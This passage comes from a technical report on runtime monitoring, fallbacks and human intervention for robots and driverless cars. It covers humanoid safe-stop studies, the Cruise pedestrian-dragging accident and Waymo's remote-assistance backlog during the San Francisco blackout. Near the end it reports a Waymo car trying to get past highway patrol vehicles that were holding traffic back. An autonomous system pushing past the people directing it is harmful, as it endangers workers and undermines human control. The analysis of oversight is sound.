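Ordinary detection rates don't show such delays, because an alarm at the last step of a failed run still counts as a detection. Römer and colleagues found this problem when they tested running totals like Sentinel's. Failed runs tend to last longer than successful ones, so the total can pass the threshold only because the run is long. Adding up only the most recent scores gave much earlier alarms, but with lower accuracy.

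The share of a run completed before an alarm is also an imperfect measure of how early the alarm comes. An alarm at 30% of the run is too late if the arm drops a glass at 20%. Huang and colleagues instead measured the delay between the start of each failure and the alarm. It averaged 0.07 seconds when simulated blood obscured the cameras, but 3.44 seconds when the needle started from an unusual position. When the robot dropped a needle, the alarm came after 0.44 seconds on average, which is too late to prevent the drop but may be soon enough to stop the robot from continuing with an empty gripper.

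At FailureSpot's best setting, alarms came on average before failure began. This is encouraging, but the average could include some alarms raised long before anything was wrong and others raised too late. ReAP addresses the delay more directly by rating actions before the robot carries them out. But it predicts only as far as the next short sequence of actions, so it may miss a mistake whose consequences take longer to appear.

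The monitor's computation also takes up some of the time available to respond. On the hardware that Liu and colleagues used, the policy took 67 ms to produce its actions. ReAP's prediction added 14 ms, for a total of 81 ms. Sampling the policy repeatedly instead, as Sentinel's action comparison does, brought the total to 224 ms. At 2 m/s, the delivery robot covers about 45 cm in 224 ms.

### Why most alarms can be false

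Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 runs, of which 5 fail, and its monitor detects 90% of failures and flags 5% of successes. It raises 4.5 true alarms on average (5 × 0.90) and about 50 false ones (995 × 0.05). Only about 8% of its alarms are true. In general, if q is the share of runs that fail, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is true is

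dq / (dq + f(1 − q)).

This effect is hard to see in laboratory tests because so many of the runs fail. In Huang and colleagues' tests, four-fifths of the runs failed. The wrist camera produced 306 true alarms and 2 false ones, so more than 99% of the alarms were true. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, 1,000 runs with 5 failures would produce about 5 true alarms and 25 false ones.

To make half of the alarms true in the first example, the engineers would have to reduce false alarms from 5% to about 0.45% of successful runs. Conformal calibration at that level needs more than 220 successful runs per task, all under the conditions in which the robot will work. The higher alarm threshold would also miss some failures that the old one caught.

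The length of a run also matters. An arm that repeats a 30-second task completes 120 runs an hour, so even with a 5% limit per run, it could raise six false alarms in that time. This may be acceptable if each alarm only slows the arm for a moment, but much less so if a person has to answer every one.

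## Stopping and other automatic fallbacks

When a monitor raises an alarm, the robot is still moving, and a person may need several seconds to respond. A fallback has to control the robot during those seconds and start early enough to succeed.

### A simple controller behind an advanced one

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described Simplex, an arrangement for using an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify. That controller normally runs the system, a simple, trusted controller serves as a backup, and a switch selects between them. According to Crenshaw (2008), the system keeps the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the advanced one.

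Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the idea with a sorting program. A fast program of unknown reliability can rearrange a list but cannot add, delete or alter items. A checker then tests whether the list is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program takes too long, a slower program that has been proved correct sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct.

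A robot's switch can often check only whether the simple controller could still recover after a proposed movement, not whether the movement is correct. It accepts a command only if the resulting state lies in R, the set of states from which the simple controller succeeds. R resembles the safe set of a safety filter, but a filter adjusts single actions, whereas Simplex replaces the whole controller. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777. Its complex normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions that a secondary controller, which uses older control laws from the Boeing 747, can stabilise.

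The switch must also allow for delays. On a dry floor, the delivery robot needs 2 m to stop from 2 m/s. If the switch checks ten times a second and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the robot may travel another 0.6 m before it starts to slow, so the switch must be set to trigger at least 2.6 m from the hazard.

Sha adds that faults in the advanced controller must not corrupt the simple one, and that the simple one must run on time and work despite every fault the designers have assumed. Separate software is not enough, because one misleading reflection can make both of the delivery robot's controllers fail if they use the same camera.

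### Stop categories and the minimal-risk condition

For most machines, the simple controller just stops the motion. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to do so, which wenglor's *Stop Category*, a page by a sensor manufacturer, summarises:

- A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, so the machine stops without control.
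- A category 1 stop brings the machine to a safe state under control and then cuts the power.
- A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the motors keep their power.

The standard ISO 13850 permits only stop categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops. *Stop Categories*, a blog post on machine safety, notes that a vertical axis may collapse when it loses power, so it may need a mechanical brake.

For automated vehicles, the term is instead "minimal-risk condition". It refers to the state in which the vehicle ends up, such as stopped on the hard shoulder, rather than how its motors lose power. Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name overstates what is required. SAE J3016, which defines the term, requires a stable stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, but not necessarily to the lowest possible level.

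The usual fallbacks of six kinds of robot show why stopping is not always harmless:

| Robot | Usual fallback | Harm it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Brakes, then cuts motor power | Keeps a trapped person pinned, or drops a load if an axis has no brake |
| Wheeled robot | Brakes and stands still | Blocks a corridor or doorway |
| Humanoid | Steps to a standstill, or goes down with its joints resisting | Falls on someone, or hits something while changing posture |
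| Drone | Hovers, flies back or lands | Runs down its battery, or lands on people or in traffic |
| Car on a freeway | Pulls over, or stops in its lane | Causes a rear-end crash, or hits someone while pulling over |
| Surgical robot | Holds its instruments still | Leaves an instrument in tissue while the patient bleeds or moves |

### Why a humanoid cannot just switch off

A humanoid's feet can push against the floor but not pull on it, and no motor directly controls how far the body leans. The robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting the forces in its joints, so its knees buckle when it loses power. An object dropped from a hip height of 0.7 m lands in less than 0.4 seconds, and a collapsing robot may take only a little longer.

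The stop categories therefore fit humanoids badly. A category 0 stop makes a standing robot fall. A category 1 stop works if the robot first reaches a posture it can hold without power, such as sitting or lying down. Standing still with the motors on amounts to a category 2 stop, which is not acceptable as an emergency stop.

The engineering association IEEE (2025) notes that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable when still. According to a proposal published by the British trade body MTA, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of mobility.

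The planned remedy is ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers legged and balancing machines that "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026 it was still a committee draft under consultation. According to Novanta, a company in the working group, development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a humanoid on a hospital ward.

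### From which states will a stop succeed?

An emergency stop can fail if it is a movement rather than a power cut. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate the probability that a given stopping policy would succeed from the robot's current state. Their robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, picked an object from a conveyor cart, carried it away and put it down. For the training data, they copied states from these runs into a simulator, triggered the stop and recorded whether the robot reached a stable stance without falling or hitting anything.

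In one set of 54 simulated runs, the stop failed when started at 28.7% of the sampled moments. Typically the legs were already still, and the upper body hit something while moving into its final posture. The stopping policy did not account for the surroundings, so a robot standing safely beside the cart could cause a collision by stopping.

On five new runs of the real robot, the monitor correctly classified 94.1% of the unsafe states but only 70.0% of the safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that a more cautious threshold, which caught more than 99% of unsafe states in simulation, meets the risk-reduction requirement of safety integrity level 2, an industrial reliability grade. This claim goes too far, because accuracy on simulated states does not measure how often a complete safety system fails. At that threshold, the monitor also classified 38% of the safe states as unsafe.

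In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) added a second fallback for when the robot can no longer stop upright. One network estimates the probability that the stop will succeed. Another estimates how close the robot will come to falling before it stands still. The robot attempts the stop only if both estimates have been favourable for five consecutive control steps (0.1 seconds). Otherwise it switches to damping, in which the motors resist movement while the robot goes down.

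In simulation, the stopping policy succeeded from 96.4% of nearly 180,000 starting states taken from recorded human motion. Success stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s and declined between 2 and 3 m/s.

A separate test of the decision rule used 16,161 simulated stops, of which 797 would have failed. The rule approved only 31 of those 797, but it also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. It therefore sent the robot into damping 2,257 times, and in two-thirds of those cases the robot could have stayed on its feet. Including the 31 failed stops, the robot went down almost three times as often as it would have without the rule. The rule reduces harm overall only if a damped fall does, on average, less than about a third as much harm as a failed stop (766/2,257). Long and colleagues did not measure this harm, and they describe their damping fallback as basic.

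They also ran 30 trials of each of five movements on a real G1. The stop failed in 28 of 30 attempts at the hardest movement and in one to three attempts at each of the three easiest. For the remaining movement, they give two conflicting figures, 1 in 30 and 50%. They had not recorded the robot's posture and inferred the falls from the estimators' own outputs. The trials are therefore weak evidence that the estimators are accurate.

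Long and colleagues also point out that stopping immediately may be the wrong choice for a robot that could stop moments later. A robot in mid-stride may be unable to stop until its foot lands. Their rule would send it into damping, although walking for another fraction of a second could bring it back to a state from which it can stop.

### Finding the limits of a balancing policy

In October 2026, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, presented a way to find out what a given fallback can handle. The fallback is a balancing policy that tries to bring the robot to an upright standstill. Their monitor learns the value

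V(x) = E[min g(x_k)], for k from 0 to 150.

Here x is the robot's state when the balancing policy takes over, and x_k is its state k steps later. The 150 steps last three seconds. The function g is zero or negative when the robot is upright and nearly still, and positive otherwise. The minimum is the value of g at the best moment of each attempt, and E averages over attempts with different friction, body weight and sensor noise.

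In a hypothetical example, g reaches −0.4 whenever the robot recovers and never drops below 0.8 when it falls. If the robot recovers in nine of ten attempts, V is −0.28. If it recovers in eight, V is −0.16. The monitor switches to balancing when V exceeds −0.2, so it would intervene with eight recoveries but not with nine.

The difficulty lies in finding training states near the limit of recovery. Ordinary walking rarely produces them. Researchers cannot simply place a simulated robot in random postures either, because a small error can push a foot through the floor and produce false physics. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a second policy, the explorer, to reach such states through movement:

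1. The balancing policy starts from ordinary standing and walking states, and the monitor learns from the outcomes. An uncertainty score shows where data are missing.
2. The explorer alters the hip movements of a walking robot and pushes its torso with up to 50 newtons. It tries to reach unfamiliar states while avoiding those that the monitor already knows to be hopeless.
3. The balancing policy takes over from the new states, and the results become training data for the next round.

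After 30 rounds, which took about six hours, the monitor classified any state that was still very uncertain as unrecoverable. In tests on states that followed a one-second, 100-newton push, the share of recoverable states it identified correctly rose over the 30 rounds from 67% to 89%, and from 43% to 87% in the hardest group. About 94% of the states it classified as recoverable were.

The explorer can find only the states that its own movements can reach. In a simpler test with a simulated car that could steer but not move sideways, the method confidently covered 66% of the recoverable states. When the researchers let the explorer push the car sideways, coverage rose to 92%. A humanoid explorer that bends only the hips and pushes the torso may likewise miss states that follow a blow to the knee.

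Feng and colleagues then let the monitor intervene while a simulated robot walked and received sudden pushes:

| Walking policy and pushes | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Runs in which the monitor intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, no pushes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Normal, pushes up to 0.3 s | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Impaired sensors, no pushes | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
| Impaired sensors, pushes up to 0.3 s | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

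With the normal policy, the monitor predicted every fall in advance, yet under the longest pushes the robot still fell in 8.9% of runs. Better detection alone would therefore help little. The robot needs a stronger balancing policy or an earlier switch to it, but switching earlier would interrupt more walks that would have ended without a fall. When the monitor predicted a fall with high confidence, the torso hit the ground 0.58 seconds later on average. Another automatic response could soften the fall in that time, but a person could hardly do so.

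All these figures come from simulation. Feng and colleagues showed the monitor working on a real G1 without further training, but report no success rate for it. They acknowledge that its estimates are uncalibrated, so a predicted failure probability of 10% doesn't necessarily mean that one attempt in ten fails.

### The Cruise accident

A fallback can also fail because the system has misidentified what happened. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan struck a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while it tried to pull over. She survived with severe injuries.

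Cruise commissioned reports from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. Koopman, a safety engineer, combined the two reports into one sequence of events and advises readers to assume that they present the company as favourably as possible. Times are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit the woman:

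| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane; braking now would have avoided contact |
| −0.25 | The car's computer commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and find the car already moving |
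| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) |

The car's first stop lasted a twentieth of a second. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent found had led the car to drive on. The car failed to detect where the woman was, registered a side impact although she had gone under the front, and misjudged its own position on the road. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them as a person.

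Cruise's pullover was meant to reduce danger, since a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. The company had also faced heavy criticism for earlier breakdowns that blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced the design. But a pullover is not a simple fallback in Sha's sense. The car has to locate itself and the kerb and detect whether anyone is near or under it, so the manoeuvre depended on the same perception that had just failed.

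The car finally stopped dragging the trapped woman because of a much simpler signal, a mismatch between wheel speed and car speed. Her body had held the car back, and a front wheel had spun. The software still had not recognised her. Without that signal, the car might have driven up to 100 feet (30 m).

Koopman recommends that a car stay still after a collision until remote staff have looked at the scene, and that nobody move it until they know where every nearby pedestrian is. In this case, waiting would have briefly blocked a city street, a minor problem compared with the injuries. Cruise later made a similar change, recalling 950 vehicles because, it told NHTSA, they could try to pull over after a crash "instead of remaining stationary".

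However, a car that stops in a fast freeway lane after a light scrape may cause a worse crash while it waits for advice. Whether it should wait or move depends on whether someone might be underneath, how fast traffic is approaching and whether the shoulder is clear. Designers can make the car rely less on perception by letting any sign of a person nearby prevent it from pulling over, and by using independent checks such as wheel slip. They cannot remove this reliance entirely, because even staying in place assumes something about the surroundings.

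### The delivery robot blocks the corridor

The delivery robot's fallback worked as designed in the flooded hospital corridor. The robot braked in time and hit nobody, but it is now standing in the middle of the evacuation route.

Suppose the corridor is 2.4 m wide, the robot 0.6 m and a hospital bed 1 m. If the robot stops in the middle, the gap on each side is 0.9 m, too narrow for a bed. If it stood against the wall, the gap would be 1.8 m and the beds could pass. The harm now comes from the robot's position 0.9 m from the wall, which the fallback did not take into account.

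A second fallback could move the robot to the wall, but like Cruise's pullover, this would require detecting who is nearby. Reflections on the water still make the camera unreliable, and a nurse may be squeezing past on the side the robot moves toward. The robot can make a mistake less harmful by moving slowly and stopping as soon as a bumper touches something. At 0.2 m/s, with the wet-floor braking of 0.5 m/s², it stops within 4 cm. But the beds would have to wait ten seconds while it covered a 2 m path to the wall.

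The designers could also fit a handle that releases the brakes, so that staff can push the robot aside. The handle would work without a camera or any information about floods, but only if someone who knows about it has a free hand and can reach it past the beds.

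## Getting a person to act in time

A nurse can push the stopped delivery robot out of the way, and an assistant in another building can tell it to move. Neither would have been much use a few seconds earlier, when the robot was still heading for the water. A person's intervention is timely if

t_detect + t_transmit + t_orient + t_decide + t_act ≤ B,

where B is the time budget. The first term is the time the runtime monitor takes to raise an alarm after the first detectable sign of danger. Transmission covers the alert on its way to the person and the command on its way back. The person also has to work out what is happening, choose a response and carry it out. Everything after detection counts as takeover time. If the robot must brake to avoid harm, B ends at the last moment when braking still works, which may be well before a collision.

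### Too late for the slide, early enough for the beds

Suppose the water begins 3 m past the corner and the first bed is 6 m past it. At 2 m/s, the robot reaches the water in 1.5 seconds. A remote assistant might need 7 seconds:

| Step | Assumed time |
|---|---|
| The monitor detects the problem | 0.5 s |
| Alert and command travel over the network | 0.5 s |
| The assistant works out what is happening | 3 s |
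| The assistant chooses a response | 2 s |
| The assistant carries it out | 1 s |
| Total | 7 s |

When the robot reaches the water, the assistant has been looking at its camera image for less than a second. Even 1.5 seconds overstates the time available, because the robot needs 2 m to stop on a dry floor. To stay out of the water, it must start braking within 1 m, or half a second. An assistant twice as fast at every human step would still need 4 seconds, and by then an unbraked robot would have hit the bed.

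The automatic fallback acts much sooner. If the monitor takes 0.5 seconds and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the robot starts braking 1.6 m from the water. It enters the water at about 0.9 m/s, slides another 0.8 m and stops 2.2 m short of the bed.

Now the robot is blocking the evacuation, and the time budget is different. Suppose the beds can wait 60 seconds before the delay harms a patient. The robot needs 10 seconds to creep to the wall, so the assistant has 50 seconds to act, which is enough to check the side cameras for a nurse squeezing past. Nothing in the robot's training or safety filter gives patients priority over linen, so whether the beds get through depends on the assistant's judgement.

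The fallback thus gives a person time to make a decision that can still affect the outcome, but only if the robot's new state stays safe while the person thinks.

### Approving, watching and being on call

In one arrangement, an assistant must approve each step before the robot moves. If the delivery robot asked before every 2 m and waited 4 seconds for each answer, its average speed would fall from 2 m/s to 0.4 m/s. This arrangement suits slow work with irreversible steps, such as a surgical cut, but works badly where standing still does harm.

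An assistant can also watch the robot continuously and interrupt when something looks wrong. Researchers call this human-gated intervention because the person decides when it begins. Already knowing the scene saves the assistant most of the orientation time, but in the corridor that still leaves about 4 seconds. Watching each robot also takes up most of one person's attention.

An on-call assistant looks at the scene only when the robot requests help, which is called robot-gated intervention. This lets one person serve many robots, but the assistant has to understand each scene from scratch, and no help comes if the robot fails to detect that it needs it.

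In February 2026 the American senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies about their remote staff and later published their replies. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff give advice only when a truck sends a request. If nobody responds, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility replied that its staff have a limited approval role, in which they suggest or approve choices that would take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour.

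Waymo's assistants are on call and do not watch the cars. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, advice arrives on average "a matter of seconds" after a request. The car stays in control while it waits, usually resolves the question before the answer comes, and can reject the advice. Waymo adds that these requests are not designed for avoiding collisions. This limit is sensible because a car at 30 mph travels 13 m every second.

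Network delay matters far more in remote driving, where a person steers and brakes from a distance, than in remote assistance, where the person advises and the vehicle drives itself. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It also reports that Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. At that speed, the car moves 1.3 m in 300 milliseconds. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) describes a compromise called trajectory guidance, in which the operator draws a path and the vehicle follows it. This method makes network delay almost harmless but can lengthen the whole interaction.

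The senator's office also criticises Waymo for employing assistants in the Philippines, where the delay is longer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. An alert and a reply would therefore take about 0.3 seconds within the United States and 0.5 seconds from abroad, which is the figure assumed for the delivery robot. For advice, the difference is small compared with the seconds a person spends looking and thinking.

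### How quickly people take over

Most of the evidence on how people take over from automation comes from drivers. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, almost all in driving simulators. The studies measured the time from an alert or a visible hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds. At 65 mph, a car travels about 79 m in that time.

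Average times in individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because people take longer when they can. In the slowest condition, the car gave a 60-second countdown. The average was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations, typically those with 8 seconds or less before a collision, and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency.

Holding a phone or another device also added 1.33 seconds to drivers' take-over time on average, in studies that directly compared driving with and without one in hand. Drivers were a full second faster the second time they took over in an experiment, which is a reason for caution because a real emergency is usually a driver's first. An alert saved 0.58 seconds compared with none. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, estimates a much larger reduction of 64.7%. Alerts shortened take-over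 time in both reviews, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

An average is also a poor basis for a safety limit. Three seconds would be enough for the average driver in these studies but too short for many others. Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers can take much longer than the mean and that collisions come from these outliers. They add that the meta-analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well they then drove.

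A driver who brakes after two seconds may not yet know what is in the next lane. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues discuss found that drivers given more notice took over more slowly but drove better afterwards. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), 37 people in a simulated car worked on another task until an alert gave them 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take control. They did so by pressing a button, which requires only a reaction. The researchers separately monitored their awareness of the situation with an eye tracker and an EEG headset, which records brain activity.

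The same distinction applies to the delivery robot. An assistant can press a stop button after a glance, but needs to know where the nurses are and which way the beds are going before choosing which wall the robot should move to.

A remote operator has more to do than a driver already in the seat. The experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) said the operator receives a notification, assesses the situation and only then sends commands. Afterwards the operator must bring the vehicle into a safe state and hand control back.

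In a November 2026 experiment, reported in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), people used a map on a screen to supervise a four-legged robot. After an alert, it took an average of 11 seconds with one kind of alert and 14 with another before the robot was exploring effectively again. These times varied widely and include both the person's response and the robot's own recovery. They suggest that the 7 seconds assumed for the delivery robot's assistant are plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm that figure.

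### When a robot should ask

Asking for help costs something, because it takes a person away from other work and may leave the robot waiting. The robot should ask if the expected loss avoided is greater than this cost:

(p₀ − p₁)L > c.

Here p₀ is the chance of harm if the robot carries on alone, p₁ is the chance of harm if it asks someone, L is the size of the harm, and c is the burden of interrupting that person. The value of p₁ has to account for late or wrong answers.

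Suppose each minute of an assistant's time counts as 1 unit, each request for help takes two minutes, and a delayed evacuation counts as a loss of 1,000 units. If the robot is blocking the beds and help lowers the chance of a delay from 40% to 5%, asking avoids an expected loss of 350 units and uses 2 units of the assistant's time. Now suppose a trolley half blocks the corridor on a quiet night, and getting stuck counts as a loss of 10 units. If help would lower the robot's chance of getting stuck from 10% to 2%, asking would avoid an expected loss of only 0.8 units. This is less than the 2 units of the assistant's time, so the robot should try to pass by itself.

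When the robot is 1.5 seconds from the water, the answer cannot arrive in time to prevent the slide. Asking therefore does not help prevent it (p₁ equals p₀), however serious the harm. The robot should still send the alert, because help may be useful once it has stopped.

Robots seldom know all these quantities, so practical methods rely on only some of them. KnowNo, an early method from 2023, lets robots that plan with a large language model ask for help when they are uncertain what to do next. The model lists possible next steps and gives each a probability. Engineers choose a cut-off by conformal calibration, which is also used to set thresholds for runtime monitors. The robot acts if only one option passes the cut-off and asks for help if several do.

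For example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 and the cut-off is 0.2, both pass, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. Calibration sets the cut-off so that the right option passes in a chosen share of tasks, such as 85%, provided that the tasks resemble the calibration examples. A robot can usually wait for an answer at a kitchen counter but not while it is sliding, and KnowNo does not account for whether the answer will come in time or how much harm a mistake would do.

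When many robots share a few human helpers, there also has to be a way to decide which robot gets help first. Fleet-DAgger, a family of methods from 2022, gives every robot a priority score and repeatedly assigns the available people to the robots with the highest scores. One version puts robots that have already broken a constraint first, then ranks the others by uncertainty. Another possible score, based on the rule for asking, is the expected loss avoided per minute of a person's attention. The blocked evacuation would score 175 (350 units for two minutes), while a robot at a jammed lift door would score 20 (20 units for one minute).

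Jiang and colleagues had a robot learn when to ask for help. Their program estimates the future reward for asking and for carrying on, and chooses the option with the higher estimate. During training, the robot earned a reward for exploring new ground and a larger one for an alert that led to useful help. It lost reward for alerts that achieved nothing. The network also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how useful an intervention would be, which correspond roughly to p₀ and p₁. The training data came from 134 simulated missions and included human interventions.

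Twenty people then supervised a real Boston Dynamics Spot robot outdoors. Each completed three 10-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with alerts from a fixed rule and one with learned alerts. The fixed rule raised an alert if the robot had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds. Participants guided the robot by placing points on the map. They also had to check the labels on objects it had found, so they could not watch it all the time.

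| Result, average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | none | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery | none | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With the learned alerts, people explored 14% more ground than with the fixed rule while answering about a third fewer alerts. Participants said alerts helped most when they were busy checking objects. The clearest gain came from alerting people at better moments. The evidence that they got the robot moving sooner is weak, because the difference in recovery time was not statistically significant.

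Most of the participants were novices, and the problems were mild, such as dead ends and narrow passages. Waiting 12 seconds before raising an alert is acceptable when a robot is stuck, but an emergency may leave less than 12 seconds to act. The training also rewarded exploration, so the program would need new data and a different reward to prioritize a blocked evacuation correctly.

### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

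Even a well-timed request does not help if every assistant is busy. On 17 February 2026, Waymo reported about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly one assistant for every 43 cars. The letter to Markey leaves out the exact ratio of staff to vehicles as a trade secret. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, so any calculation of the workload has to use invented request rates.

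Suppose each of 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. That is 90,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to keep 25 people busy. If the requests arrive independently, the number of busy assistants varies around 25 with a standard deviation of about 5 (the square root of 25), so 70 assistants would almost always be enough.

Suppose 1,000 of the cars are in one city and all request help at the same moment. The other 2,000 cars still occupy about 17 assistants. The remaining 53 assistants can answer 106 requests a minute, so the last car waits more than nine minutes.

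The queue may also keep re-forming. Suppose each car drives for five minutes after an answer, then meets another problem and stops to ask again. If no car had to wait, they would send about 180 requests a minute, but the assistants can answer only 106. Each car would wait nearly four minutes for every answer, and almost half of the 1,000 cars would be stopped at any moment.

These results depend on the invented rates, and real cars may keep driving while they wait. But they show why average demand is a poor basis for staffing. Independent requests for help even out across a large fleet, but a flood or a power cut makes many cars need help at once.

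A company can reduce demand for help as well as hire more people. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it watches how busy its staff are and takes robotaxis out of service, calls in more staff or transfers requests to another centre if necessary. Reducing how often the cars request help also works. If the 1,000 cars in the example drove for 20 minutes between requests, they would send about 49 a minute, and the assistants could keep up.

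### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo says that a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog, and that slow answers contributed to congestion on streets that were already overloaded.

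The number of stranded cars is less certain than some accounts suggest. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, says in its summary of a city hearing on 2 March 2026 that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a city supervisor at the hearing cited 1,593 stoppages, based on data Waymo had submitted to the California Public Utilities Commission. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that the count covered stops of at least two minutes. A car that stopped at three junctions could therefore be counted three times, so fewer than 1,500 separate cars may have been involved.

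Waymo said at a state hearing in January that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFCTA's summary reports that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 instances, and first responders removed at least two themselves.

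Waymo told the hearing that the surge of requests had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders, who are best placed to report a blocked ambulance. City officials said the company took almost an hour to respond in one case. The company would not tell the supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise accident, attributed the problem to an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). That description fits the evidence well, because stopping to ask was reasonable for a single car but became dangerous when hundreds of cars did it at once and the company kept them on the road.

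More assistants would not have solved every problem. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the outage also knocked out cellular networks, which remote help depends on. Waymo says a car without a connection can drive on and find a place to pull over, but a car in a traffic jam may not be able to reach one. Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant who handles each car separately may first help a car that another one is still blocking.

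Waymo paused its service during the outage and told its cars to park. It has since begun giving them information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some of the checks a person used to make.

### When police and firefighters move the car

If remote help fails, someone near the car has to move it. Waymo has a roadside team for this, but the company has also relied on emergency workers. An investigation by the technology site TechCrunch, published on 25 March 2026, identified at least six emergencies in which police or firefighters had to drive a Waymo car, according to *Waymo Robotaxis Force First Responders Into Roadside Assistance Role* (2026), a machine-written news report from The Machine Herald.

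TechCrunch obtained recordings and incident reports through public records requests. The Verge Today's *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters* (2026) quotes a call in which a Waymo employee told a 911 dispatcher that the highway patrol had turned traffic round but "our car is not able to turn around". The employee wanted officers at the scene to drive the car away. Remote staff had recognised the problem but needed someone there to solve it.

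In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance crew responding to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a police officer drove the car into a nearby parking garage within a minute and a half of arriving. The local ambulance service told Axios that the incident had no significant impact on patient care (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026).

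The officer intervened quickly enough, but the 90 seconds began only when he or she reached the scene. A person at the scene needs no network connection and can see the whole street, but travel can use up the available time if nobody is nearby. The car also needs controls that a stranger can operate. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its vehicles.

These rescues take police and firefighters away from the emergency. Futurism reported that Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's emergency management department, testified that first responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance". At the March hearing, the city and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on first responders.

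On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that workers could clear debris. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) describes video of a Waymo car trying to get past the patrol vehicles, one of two incidents that preceded the state's freeway order. According to Freedom Bunker (2026), a site that reposts news, the highway patrol said that several officers had to block the car with their cruisers before it stayed back with the other traffic.

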